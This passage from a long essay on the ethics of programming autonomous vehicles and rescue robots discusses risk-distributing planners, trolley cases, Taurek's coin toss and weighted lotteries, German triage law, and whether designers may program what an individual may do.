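Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule about choosing between victims. Section 2 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use improves road safety in Great Britain.

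British criminal law already uses a similar standard for people. Drivers commit the offence of dangerous driving if they drive far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. Much of this standard concerns what drivers do before an emergency, such as slowing down near a school and leaving enough room to stop. The comparison is less helpful once the brakes have failed, because careful and competent people might disagree about whether to swerve, and a human driver may have no time to decide.

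A British court or regulator could still use the standard to rule out some programs. It would be hard to argue that a careful and competent driver would mount the pavement and hit a pedestrian after calculating that this would save more lives. But that conclusion would come from what people expect of a good driver, since the act does not ban sacrificing bystanders.

The standard was not yet fully in operation in 2026. In June 2025 the government said that small commercial pilots of self-driving taxi- and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026. It planned to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027.

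### A planner that spreads risk

Both countries' laws leave manufacturers to decide how a car should divide risk among people in ordinary traffic. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) proposes a planner that does this without choosing a victim. The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates the risk to every person nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It then looks for the path with the best distribution of risk.

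The planner combines five principles. It is designed to keep total risk low, give priority to whoever would be worst off, and treat people equally. It also takes account of responsibility, so that someone who creates a danger can be exposed to more of the risk, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. The designers turn several of these principles into numerical penalties, weight them and add them together.

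The principles can conflict, as in this simplified example with invented figures. A car overtaking a cyclist can either pass close by or move towards the oncoming traffic. The figures are expected serious injuries per million such manoeuvres.

| Path | Cyclist | Car's passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Move towards oncoming traffic | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

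Minimising total risk favours passing close to the cyclist. Giving priority to the worst off favours moving over, because that lowers the highest individual risk from 4 to 3. Equal treatment also favours moving over, because it narrows the gap between the two people's risks from 4 to 1. A limit of 3.5 on anyone's risk would also rule out the closer path. The car could stay behind the cyclist instead, but that gives up speed for safety, and no car can do that without limit.

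Goodall (2014) similarly argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a car following Asimov's First Law, which requires it to prevent all harm to humans, might never leave the driveway, because any journey carries some risk. Taken literally, the law would even forbid the car to brake sharply to avoid a crash, since that could give its passengers whiplash. A limit on acceptable risk avoids these problems, but somebody has to set it.

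Geisslinger and colleagues demonstrated the planner in selected situations, then analysed its principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The simulations show that software can apply all five principles at once in many kinds of traffic, without data on the age or sex of anyone involved, but they can't show which weights are right. The researchers also accept that such a planner can't guarantee traffic without accidents.

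The planner's design partly meets Rawls's objection, because a low total risk can't by itself justify putting most of the danger on one person. It still allows trade-offs, so if the weight on total risk is high enough, the car will expose a lone cyclist to more danger to protect several other people. A deontologist who wanted absolute protection for bystanders would have to add a rule that removed certain paths before the planner weighed the rest, much as the limit on risk does.

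### Whether trolley cases matter for cars

Many engineers think philosophers have spent too much time on crashes in which a car must choose whom to kill. Such cases are rare, and better sensors and brakes should make them rarer. A car may also lack the information it has in philosophers' examples. The Ethics Commission admitted in 2017 that no system could yet reliably predict the effects of a crash and compare the harm to different people.

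Goodall doubts that better technology will remove the problem. A car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side can't avoid a distracted lorry driver approaching from behind, however good its software is. In another of his examples, a bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus swings back, but risks the worst collision between the two vehicles if it doesn't. The software could compare these paths by expected value, scoring each possible result by its severity. Goodall thinks calculating the options and probabilities is the hardest part technically, while assigning the severities is the hardest morally.

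A choice between victims that almost no individual driver will ever face could still occur regularly across a large manufacturer's fleet. Goodall's figures for the United States in 2009 include 45,435 vehicles involved in fatal crashes, or about one for every 65 million miles driven. If one in a thousand of their drivers had faced such a choice, there would have been about 45 cases that year. The proportion is invented, and it would be much lower if automated cars drove more carefully than people.

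Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley cases can be useful even if no car ever encounters one. He rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and three other arguments for ignoring them. Like a controlled experiment, a trolley case changes one feature, such as whether a death is a means or a side effect, and keeps everything else the same to test whether that feature matters morally. If it does, it may also matter in traffic, where many features vary at once. Keeling also separates the question of what makes an action right from the engineering problem of making a car act rightly. A company could learn from the footbridge case that it is wrong to use people, even if it never programs a car to handle that case.

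The reply justifies using trolley cases to find principles, but it doesn't show that such cases are enough to design a car. They usually leave out probability, and they seldom cover who created the danger or how much delay is worth a small gain in safety. All of these matter when a car overtakes a cyclist. The car must decide how much room to leave and whether to wait, and it will do so many times a day even if it never has to choose between two victims.

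## Fair chances when only one person can be saved

Asimov's First Law forbids leaving either person in the river, so it can't determine which one the robot should save. Any duty to rescue people has the same gap unless it includes a way to choose between them.

Programmers who turn the laws into code can fill this gap without noticing. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a robot, built by Vanderelst and Winfield, that predicted the results of its planned actions every few seconds. It attached a penalty to each predicted breach of a law, with the heaviest for breaches of the First Law. At the river, such a robot would predict a breach whichever car it went to, and the penalties would be equal. If its programmers multiplied each penalty by the probability of harm, the robot would go to Spooner, but they would have added a rule that isn't in Asimov's law.

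Nallur asks whether a machine should prioritise a wounded adult with a better chance of recovery or attend to children first, whatever their condition. It could also toss a coin, hold a lottery that favours one person, or obey a victim who asks it to save someone else.

### Children first, or the person a victim chooses

A children-first rule could rest on the years a child has ahead, but at the river those years weren't enough to outweigh Spooner's better odds. The rule could also rest on the girl having lived fewer years than Spooner. If everyone has a claim to a reasonable share of life, hers is more urgent, whatever the odds of saving her.

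Ignoring the odds is also the rule's weakness. A robot that followed it strictly would try to save a child with a 1% chance of survival instead of an adult with a 99% chance. Designers could limit the rule, for example by putting a child first only if the child's chance is at least half the adult's. The girl's chance is about a quarter of Spooner's, so the robot would still save him under that limit. Someone who thinks she should come first would need to justify a limit low enough to include her.

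Spooner's shout is a better argument for saving her. If he was giving up his own claim to rescue, only hers remained, and the robot was wrong to keep comparing the two. That would also explain his remark that 11% was more than enough.

But a man trapped under water may be concussed or panicking. Doctors normally check that patients understand what they are doing before accepting a refusal of life-saving treatment, and the robot had only seconds. A consequentialist would add that swapping a 45% chance of saving a life for an 11% chance is a loss even if the person who bears it agrees. The rule also doesn't cover victims who are silent or unconscious. Designers would also have to make the robot ignore demands to be rescued first, so that victims couldn't improve their chances by shouting.

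### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) makes the best-known argument for tossing a coin. Someone has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

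Taurek believes, as he suspects many people do, that it would be permissible to give the drug to David if David were a friend. Personal preferences don't usually override serious duties. An army doctor with five soldiers to treat, for example, can't give their medicine to a foreign friend instead. If there were a duty to save the larger number, liking David would be far too weak a reason to override it, so Taurek concludes that there is no such duty.

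Taurek also attacks the claim that five deaths are worse than one. Suppose the drug belongs to David, and someone asks him to give it up because it would be worse if the five died. Taurek expects David to ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but he thinks people are different because their deaths matter chiefly for what they themselves lose.

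Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, replies that these examples are appealing because David owns the drug and because a morality that required people to give up their lives or their friends would be very demanding, not because of the numbers. If six sick people found the drug in a first-aid kit in the wilderness, David might well think it selfish to insist that his life weigh as much as the other five lives together. A stranger handing out the drug gives up nothing by saving the five. Even if it is permissible to save David, saving the five could still be better.

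### Replies from Kamm and Scanlon

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon try to show, without relying on consequentialism, that a rescuer must save the larger number. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) explains their reasoning with a case in which one patient, Alan, needs a whole dose of medicine and two others, Bob and Christine, need half each.

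If only Alan and Bob were ill, the rescuer could save either. If Christine is also ill and the rescuer may still choose either side, her life seems to make no difference to the decision, which is unfair to her. Kamm and Scanlon add that the reason to save Alan balances the reason to save Bob, so the reason to save Christine should break the tie.

Doggett thinks both arguments fail. Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, since anyone who saves Bob must now save her too. If balancing is a procedure for deciding whom to save, it is like a rigged ballot, because everyone knows beforehand that the larger group will win.

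In another argument that Lawlor reports, Kamm starts from the claim that it is worse if B and C both die than if B alone dies. Since A's death would be as bad as B's, she concludes that it is also worse if B and C die than if A dies. Lawlor calls the result a stalemate because Taurek can deny the first claim. Taurek would agree that it is worse for C if both die, but not that it is worse from an impersonal point of view.

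### From numbers to odds

Much of this debate doesn't apply at the river, where there is only one person on each side. Nobody is in Christine's position, and Taurek's point that losses can't be added together doesn't count against the robot, because it isn't adding any. If Spooner and the girl had the same odds of survival, Kamm would have required the robot to give them equal chances of rescue, for example by tossing a coin.

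Kamm's argument about A, B and C can be adapted to cases where the odds differ. A 45% chance of surviving is better for Spooner than an 11% chance. If the girl's life matters as much as his, we can substitute her for him on one side of the comparison, so a 45% chance for him is better than an 11% chance for her. Taurek can't easily deny the first step this time, because it concerns what is better for one person. He would have to reject the substitution by arguing that a 45% chance for Spooner is better for him and worse for the girl.

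David's question also applies when one person is more likely to be saved than another. Lawlor imagines a rescuer who can swim out either to Smith, with a 10% chance of saving him, or to Jones, with a 20% chance. Going to Jones is better for Jones and worse for Smith, and Lawlor argues that Taurek, to be consistent, would have to toss a coin here too.

Taurek may be able to favor Spooner without adding up different people's losses, because he tells rescuers to compare what each individual stands to lose. If the robot turned away, Spooner would lose a 45% chance of living and the girl would lose an 11% chance, so his loss is larger if losses are measured in chances. But if each of them stands to lose a life, the losses are equal. Taurek didn't have to choose between these descriptions because the drug in his example always works. Even if he chose the first, he might not accept a duty to save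 Spooner, because he denies that a stranger must always prevent the larger of two people's losses.

Because the drug is certain to work, tossing a coin between David and the five gives everyone the same chance of getting it and the same chance of living. At the river, a coin would give both people a 50% chance of being chosen, but Spooner would have a 22.5% chance of surviving and the girl 5.5%. To make their chances of survival equal, the robot would need a lottery that chose the girl about 80% of the time. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009) suggests that Taurek relied on an "Equal Greatest Chance principle". If that means the greatest chance of survival that everyone can have equally, it favours this lottery over the coin.

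Lawlor discusses another way to equalise the chances. The rescuer tosses a coin and, if it picks Jones, ties bricks to his own feet so that Jones's chance also falls to 10%. Lawlor agrees that this is absurd but replies that Taurek was answering a question about one situation, not defending a general principle of equal chances. The robot at the river could do the equivalent by tossing a coin and then deliberately bungling some of its rescues of Spooner, leaving each person with a 5.5% chance. The lottery that favours the girl is less wasteful because it gives them 8.8% each. But compared with a coin toss followed by a full rescue effort, it lowers Spooner's chance by 13.7 percentage points to raise hers by 3.3.

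Lawlor himself thinks both success and equal chances have value. If the odds were 19.9% for Smith and 20% for Jones, he thinks it plausible to toss a coin. If they were 0.01% and 99.99%, the rescuer should go to Jones. Someone who cares only about the better odds would treat both cases the same way, as would someone who always tosses a coin, but most people would hesitate only over the first. Lawlor doesn't say how large the gap must be before tossing a coin becomes wrong.

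### Claims of different strengths

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness could supply the lottery's weights. He holds that fairness requires meeting people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that a weighted lottery is a substitute when the good can't be divided. Someone whose claim is twice as strong as another person's gets twice the chance of winning.

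The lottery weights in the river case depend on what makes a claim to rescue strong. If claims depend on need, they are equal, because both people will die without help, and the robot should toss a coin. If claims depend on likely benefit, the ratio is 45 to 11, and Spooner should win about 80% of the time. If a claim is stronger the less life someone has had, the girl should have a better chance in the lottery than she would on benefit alone. Critics have argued that the weights Broome's theory requires are almost impossible to calculate. The robot's percentages make the calculation easy only if its designers have already decided that a person's claim depends on their chance of survival.

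In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. He still thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. In his theory, fairness alone doesn't require a rescue. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that it is perfectly fair for all candidates to get the same amount, even if that is "none at all". By that standard, a robot that let both people drown would be perfectly fair. Anyone who recommends a lottery at the river therefore has to say how many additional deaths they would accept for the sake of fairness.

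### Five rules in 1,000 rescues

Suppose robots face 1,000 accidents, each with an adult who has Spooner's odds and a girl who has Sarah's. Suppose also that the estimates are right and anyone left behind drowns. The table gives the expected results, with percentages rounded.

| Rule | Robot goes to the girl | Adult survives | Girl survives | Survivors in 1,000 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better odds first | 0% | 45% | 0% | 450 |
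| Lottery weighted by odds | 19.6% | 36.2% | 2.2% | 383 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 280 |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 80.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 177 |
| Girl first | 100% | 0% | 11% | 110 |

Luck would usually move each total by no more than about 30, so the order would almost always be the same.

Every time a robot goes to the girl instead of the adult, it gives up 0.34 expected lives (0.45 − 0.11). Over 1,000 accidents, the lottery weighted by odds saves 67 fewer lives than the better-odds-first rule, the coin 170 fewer, the equalising lottery 273 fewer and the girl-first rule 340 fewer. Someone who favours the coin must think that giving two people an equal chance of being chosen is worth at least 0.17 of a life per accident. Under each of these alternatives to better odds first, about four more adults die for every additional girl saved.

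Because that rate never changes, many people who sympathise with the girl have no reason to want a lottery. If they care only about her chance of rescue, and value each increase in it equally, then either every attempt to save her is worth the loss of 0.34 lives, and the robot should always go to her, or none is, and it should always go to the adult. A lottery is best only for someone who values equality itself, or who thinks the step from no chance to some chance matters more than later increases. Lawlor's wish to give each person some chance could therefore justify a lottery, and might be a reason to prefer one in which 67 lives were lost to one in which 273 were.

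Consequentialists can value chances too. Peterson argues in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, on purely consequentialist grounds, for distributing pandemic influenza vaccine by lottery. A consequentialist who reasoned this way at the river would have to count something besides survivors in the outcome, such as the fact that the girl had a chance.

Tossing a coin loses more lives the further apart the two people's chances are. In Lawlor's case of 19.9% against 20%, tossing a coin instead of going to Jones would lose one more life in every 2,000 rescues. The respondents to the British ventilator survey who would have tossed a coin between patients with 49% and 51% chances were accepting a loss of 10 lives in 1,000. The loss would be 50 in 1,000 with Smith at 10% and Jones at 20%, and about 500 in 1,000 with 0.01% against 99.99%. A person can consistently toss a coin in the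 first two cases and refuse to at the river, where it would lose 170 lives in 1,000.

### Whether a lottery avoids the decision

Scanlon objects even to a weighted lottery. In a passage that Doggett quotes, he says that once a rescuer has taken full account of the reason for saving each person, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". On this view, the robot could save Spooner rather than the girl in the river without treating her unfairly, because it had considered her chance of survival and found it smaller than his. Holding a lottery afterwards would replace that reasoned decision with luck.

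Lawlor has a related worry that if a rescuer holds a weighted lottery between one person and a million, the one person will occasionally win, and a million people who could have been saved will die. At the river, the lottery weighted by odds would send robots to the girl in about one accident in five, even though those accidents would be no different from the rest.

These objections are convincing when there is a good reason to prefer one person. But if the claims are equal, a robot without a lottery would still have to choose somebody. It might choose the person its camera saw first, which could systematically favour people on one side of the road. A lottery prevents this and gives neither victim grounds for complaint.

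Designers who use a lottery are still responsible for the decision. They have to choose its weights, and the two weighted lotteries in the table differ by about 206 lives. If they choose the coin to avoid saying whose claim is stronger, they have in practice decided to treat a 45% chance and an 11% chance alike.

### Rules that people could accept in advance

Taurek does allow numbers to matter for a public rescue service. In his example, a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship is midway between them. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north. The islanders own the ship, and when they bought it, none of them knew where they would be in an eruption. A policy of saving the larger number gave each islander the best chance of being saved, so they could all agree to it.

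The argument fails if the southerners always live in the south. They would pay the same as the northerners for less protection, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably insist on a fairer policy or a lower contribution.

A town buying a rescue robot could reason the same way about odds. Suppose residents know that they might be in an accident like the one at the river, but not which victim they would be. With the chances at 45% and 11%, better odds first gives a resident a higher chance of surviving than any other rule in the table if they expect to be the stronger victim in more than about 20% of such accidents. Most people would reach that share over a lifetime, because children grow up. Someone with a lifelong condition that always lowers their odds would not, and has the same complaint as Taurek's southerners.

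### Triage law in Germany

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of people with disabilities went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court because they feared that doctors would turn them away if intensive care ran short. On 16 December 2021 the court held that the legislature had failed in its constitutional duty to protect them from discrimination and told it to act without delay. The court was concerned that doctors might assume that a disability meant poor prospects, though it did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the current illness.

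In 2022 parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. It applied to doctors, not machines, and covered shortages of intensive care caused by an infectious disease. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival. They could not disadvantage anyone because of disability, frailty or age, among other grounds, and could consider other illnesses only if these significantly reduced the patient's short-term chances of survival. Two experienced specialists had to agree on the decision. Patients already in treatment kept their places even if someone with a better chance of survival arrived.

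By analogy, this rule would let the robot compare 45% with 11% and go to Spooner. It would not let the robot put the girl first because of her age or count the extra years she might live. If the robot already had hold of her, the rule would not let it let go to help Spooner.

Section 5c barred doctors from counting age and frailty in their own right, much as the German ethics commission barred crash programs from using personal features, but both could still affect the estimate of survival. The section therefore protected people with disabilities from prejudice about their prospects and from comparisons of long-term life expectancy. Unlike a lottery, it gave no chance of a bed to a patient whose short-term odds really were lower than everyone else's.

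Doctors then challenged the statute, and in a decision published in November 2025 the court declared its allocation rules void. The rules restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and the court held that the power to enact them belonged to the states, not the federal parliament. The ruling was about who may make such rules, so it left open whether a state could adopt short-term survival as the criterion again.

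## Judging the single choice or the program behind it

A programmer who tells a rescue robot whom to save is much like a parliament that writes a triage rule for every hospital. Both are deciding for people they can't yet identify. The robot may never find two people in a river, or it may find twenty such pairs. Someone who complains that it saved the wrong person may be objecting to that one rescue, or to a program that would make the same choice in every rescue like it.

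Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that the answers to these two complaints can differ. An engineer who programs a car to brake sharply before it hits a pedestrian gives it a disposition, or standing tendency, to brake whenever that danger arises. She doesn't make it brake on any particular occasion.

### Whether a machine may do only what a person may do

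Francis and Karhu argue against an assumption they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis. According to this thesis, people may program an autonomous system to do a kind of act in a given situation if and only if an impartial human may do the same kind of act in the same situation. Two acts are of the same kind if they have the same morally relevant effects, so a robot and a human who could each save the same person from the same harm face the same situation.

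If the thesis were true, designers could ask what a decent stranger should do at the river and program the robot to do it. The obvious argument for the thesis is that what ought to happen depends on the effects of the options, which are the same whoever acts. Francis and Karhu reply that today's machines have no moral obligations. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread only in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't. In that sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire on a valid order even if the target is an innocent civilian, but a human operator plainly ought not to.

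Talbot, Jenkins and Purves also start from the claim that robots are not moral agents. According to a review of *Robot Ethics 2.0* in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, they conclude that robots should follow a consequentialist ethics, but deny that this alone permits humans, who are moral agents, to build such robots.

In the river case, the thesis seems too permissive. It implies that if a human passer-by may save either the man or the girl, designers may program robots to save either. But a program that always goes to the man leaves behind every girl in her position, not just the one a passer-by would leave. In a talk listed as Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar Todd Karhu*, Karhu named the difference between doing something once and doing it many times as one way the thesis might fail.

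### When other people know the program

When people know how a machine is programmed, they may change what they do before it acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about people whose dispositions are visible to others. Such people can be better off if they are disposed to act against their own interests, so it can be rational to acquire an irrational disposition.

In Francis and Karhu's example, a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to every hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, killing both kidnappers and hostages. If the department publishes the program, would-be kidnappers know that they will almost certainly die, so probably nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think it may well be permissible to program the robots this way, although it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack once someone has taken hostages.

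The example depends on almost complete deterrence. Suppose negotiators handle 20 hostage-takings a year and four hostages die (the figures are invented). If the robots deter 19 of the 20 but kill all five hostages in the last one, one more hostage dies than with negotiators. One hostage-taker who is desperate or has never heard of the robots is enough to produce that result. Francis and Karhu's other example is a machine that destroys the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at its owner's country. They stipulate that rival states are certain to behave rationally and that no accident can occur, but no real designer could rely on either condition.

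A program that people know about can also have bad effects in less extreme cases. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting that one will probably do less harm. A human driver who did this once would hardly affect how other people ride. But if every car followed this rule and riders knew it, they would have a reason not to wear helmets. The program could then cause more deaths overall, even if it chose the less harmful crash every time. This matters much less at the river, since few people would drive differently because of whom a rescue robot favours.

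### The Medical Robot case

Programmers also know less than a human at the scene would. In Francis and Karhu's main example, three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. They all have a disease that will reach the same stage in all three, and the three possible stages are equally likely. A robot can give a drug to all of the patients or to none.

| Stage of the disease | Without the drug | With the drug |
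|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle die | Ali dies |
| B | Ali and Annabelle die | Bianca dies |
| AB | Ali and Bianca die | Annabelle dies |

In Case One, a human directs the robot and knows which stage the disease has reached. Giving the drug would mean knowingly killing one healthy patient to save two. Francis and Karhu expect most people to refuse, including many who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

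In Case Two, the disease has reached one of the stages, but the operator doesn't know which and must decide at once. The drug lowers each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so giving it seems permissible.

In Case Three, the disease has not yet progressed, and a programmer must decide irreversibly whether the robot will give the drug when it does. The stage will be known by then, but the programmer doesn't know it now. As in Case Two, the drug halves each patient's risk, so it again seems permissible to choose it. If that choice is permissible but giving the drug in Case One is wrong, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false. Utilitarians can avoid this conclusion because they would also give the drug in Case One.

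A defender of the thesis can appeal to the Principle of Full Information, which Francis and Karhu take from the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Under this principle, someone who knows they would rightly rank one option above another, however the facts turned out, should rank it higher now. The operator in Case Two knows that, whichever stage the disease has reached, full information would show that giving the drug means killing an identifiable healthy patient. If that is wrong at every stage, the operator should refuse without waiting to learn the stage.

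Francis and Karhu reply first with an example about aspirin. According to common sense, preventing one death matters more than preventing millions of headaches. Delivering millions of painkillers adds traffic, which is bound to kill a few people, so someone with full information would know that the deliveries killed people and only relieved headaches. The principle therefore implies that the deliveries should stop, yet few people believe that. The example shows that common sense conflicts with the principle, but a critic could keep the principle and decide that enough headaches do outweigh a death.

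Their better argument uses Case Four, which is like Case Two except that three separate drugs each affect only one patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3. Giving it resembles operating on an unconscious man whose cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him, when the surgery itself has a 1/3 chance of killing him. It would be absurd to withhold the operation merely because, if he died from it, the surgeon would have caused his death. The same reasoning applies to Bianca's drug and to Annabelle's. But giving all three drugs has exactly the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two.

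An opponent could object that giving all three drugs is wrong even if giving each one is not, because an operator who gives all three knows that exactly one patient will die as a result. But a surgeon who performs hundreds of dangerous operations also knows that some patients will die of them. If that knowledge made the whole series wrong, much risky medicine would have to stop. The reply therefore succeeds for Case Two.

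The argument is less secure for Case Three. The operator in Case Two can't find out the stage in time, but the robot in Case Three gets the information before it acts and is programmed not to use it. That is defensible only because, with the single drug, the robot couldn't do better by using the information. With the three separate drugs, the programmer could tell the robot to treat only the two patients who needed treatment, and all three would live. A designer who doesn't know whom a robot will meet should ask what the robot could learn on arrival that would help it save more people.

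### Killing at a later stage

Johann Frick, another philosopher, suspects that this reasoning could let people evade responsibility for a killing by having a machine do it. His Decomposition Test covers procedures with several stages, each involving a voluntary act by a person or by a machine acting in a person's place. It permits such a procedure only if what the procedure requires at every stage can be justified to each person at that time. The Medical Robot presumably fails this test when it kills one identified patient to save two.

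Frick's own example is a machine that picks ten children by fair lottery from 100 with paraplegia, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. He thinks nobody may start the machine, even if a 90% chance of a cure is worth the risk to each child. But he would allow a doctor to give every child a pill with the same odds. The two differ, in his view, because the experiment includes a stage at which the machine kills ten children whom the lottery has already identified.

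Francis and Karhu answer that nobody is acting when the machine kills, so only the human decision to start it needs a justification. They also change the example so that pressing a button kills ten random children at once, and doctors later experiment on the bodies. None of the children had objected to this use of their bodies. Nobody in this version harms children already identified, but it seems just as wrong. They conclude that both versions are wrong because people kill children to use their bodies. The rule against using people explains both verdicts, so Frick's example gives little support to his test.

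The problem is harder if someone can override the program. Suppose a doctor arrives in Case Three after the stage is known and can switch the robot off. The programmer seems to have been right to program the robot to give the drug, and the doctor would seem right to stop it. But it makes no sense to write a program one expects to override. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to programs that nobody can override. Alternatively, a fair procedure may be a reason to accept its result. They imagine dividing resources among ten people, either by giving each person ten units or by holding a lottery that gives eight people 12 units and two people five. Before the draw, each person can expect an average of 10.6 units from the lottery. Once people have held it, they arguably shouldn't go back to equal shares just because they know who lost.

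A company with remote operators for its rescue robots would face this problem. An operator who saw the girl on camera might send the robot to her, whatever the program recommended. If operators usually did this, the company would in effect have a children-first rule, and any estimate of lives saved by the better-odds program would be wrong.

### Rare conflicts in large fleets

Talbot and colleagues argue that it is often permissible for designers to ignore constraints, because a self-driving car will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and doing the most good. They suggest that as probabilities fall, the reason against imposing a possible harm may weaken faster than the probability of the harm, while the reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to its probability. It might then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01%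 chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of the same cure. It could therefore be permissible to program a machine to kill one person to cure the headaches if there were only a 0.01% chance that the situation would arise.

Francis and Karhu doubt the premise that reasons against harm and reasons for benefit respond differently to probability. They also show that the argument wouldn't help a large manufacturer. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting the conflict, a manufacturer of 100,000 cars should expect about ten conflicts, and the chance of having none is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%. A hobbyist who builds one car might claim that the conflict will probably never happen, but a manufacturer using the same program is almost certain to cause a death.

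A large fleet also changes how much risk a machine should take. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether a machine should choose as a stand-in for its user, who faces one decision, or for its designer or a regulator, who is responsible for many. In another invented example, a rescue system can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A cautious human might reasonably save the one. But if the choice comes up 1,000 times, the cautious program saves 1,000 people, while the gamble saves about 1,500 and has practically no chance of saving fewer than 1,000. Thoma concludes that someone designing for the whole fleet should have each machine maximise expected value, although a user facing a single decision may reasonably be cautious.

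If only survival counts, being cautious doesn't change the choice at the river, because each option is a chance of saving one life. Even the most cautious rescuer would prefer a 45% chance to an 11% chance.

The fleet perspective matters more when machines affect one another. Thoma reports that the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that if car owners could choose their own crash settings, each might choose a selfish one, even though everyone would be better off if all the cars were more altruistic. A mandatory setting could then be in everyone's interest. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) adds that a designer choosing for the whole fleet can ask which driving styles are safest together, whereas someone choosing for one car has to take the other cars' behaviour as fixed.

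Even a simple rule can leave unclear whether it applies to each machine separately or to a group of machines jointly. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) considers a possible Mercedes-Benz policy under which a car never chooses an action guaranteed to kill more of its own occupants than necessary. The policy might restrict each car or all Mercedes-Benz cars together, and the paper treats the first reading as the likely one. In Della Foresta's motorway example, a car with one occupant could make room for a car with five by driving off the road. The car would stay in its lane under a policy that protected each car's occupants separately, but could drive off the road under one that protected the occupants of both cars together.

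### Rule consequentialism as advice to designers

Rule consequentialists have always cared about dispositions, so their theory is easy to apply to programs. Hooker describes adopting a moral code as acquiring settled tendencies to act and react in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version of the theory from 1712, in which Berkeley wrote that the rule should serve the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

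*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) restates the theory in terms a programmer could use. A set of rules is a policy covering every situation, and it may include chance, so a lottery can count as a policy. The designer should choose the policy with the best overall outcomes. In the notation used earlier for a single act, the expected value of a program *π* is

EV(*π*) = Σ P(*s* | *π*) × EV(*π* in *s*)

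where P(*s* | *π*) is the probability of situation *s* if designers adopt the program, and EV(*π* in *s*) is the expected value of what the program does there.

If the program doesn't affect which situations arise, and nobody responds to it, the best program is the one that takes the best act in each situation. This is a version of an old objection, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. The theories can still differ in practice. Hooker prefers rules because people can't reliably work out the best act in each case, and the economist John Harsanyi prefers them because they bring coordination and better incentives. These reasons also apply to machines. A robot relying on a few seconds of murky video may choose worse than one following a rule based on thousands of accidents, and motorcyclists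 may stop wearing helmets if wearing one makes them more likely to be hit.

Critics accuse rule consequentialists of worshipping rules, because rule consequentialists keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good. Suppose each rescue robot in a flood stays in its own stretch of river, so that two robots never go to the same victim. One robot detects a man drowning just beyond its boundary, where no other robot can reach him. If the boundary exists only to save lives, letting him die to respect it seems foolish. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes the philosopher Eric Wiland's charge that it is "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they do and then refuse to judge individual actions in the same way.

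This charge is weaker against a fleet of robots than against a person. A human lifeguard can break the rule once without changing anyone else's behaviour. If a robot crosses its boundary because of its program, every robot with that program will cross in similar circumstances, so the alternative to keeping the rule is a program with an exception. Suppose that over 1,000 floods the exception would save 30 people whom no other robot could reach, but 50 others would drown because their robot had left to help someone who didn't need it. The exception would lead to 20 more deaths overall, even though keeping the rule would look foolish in each of the 30 cases. If the numbers were reversed, a rule consequentialist would add the exception.

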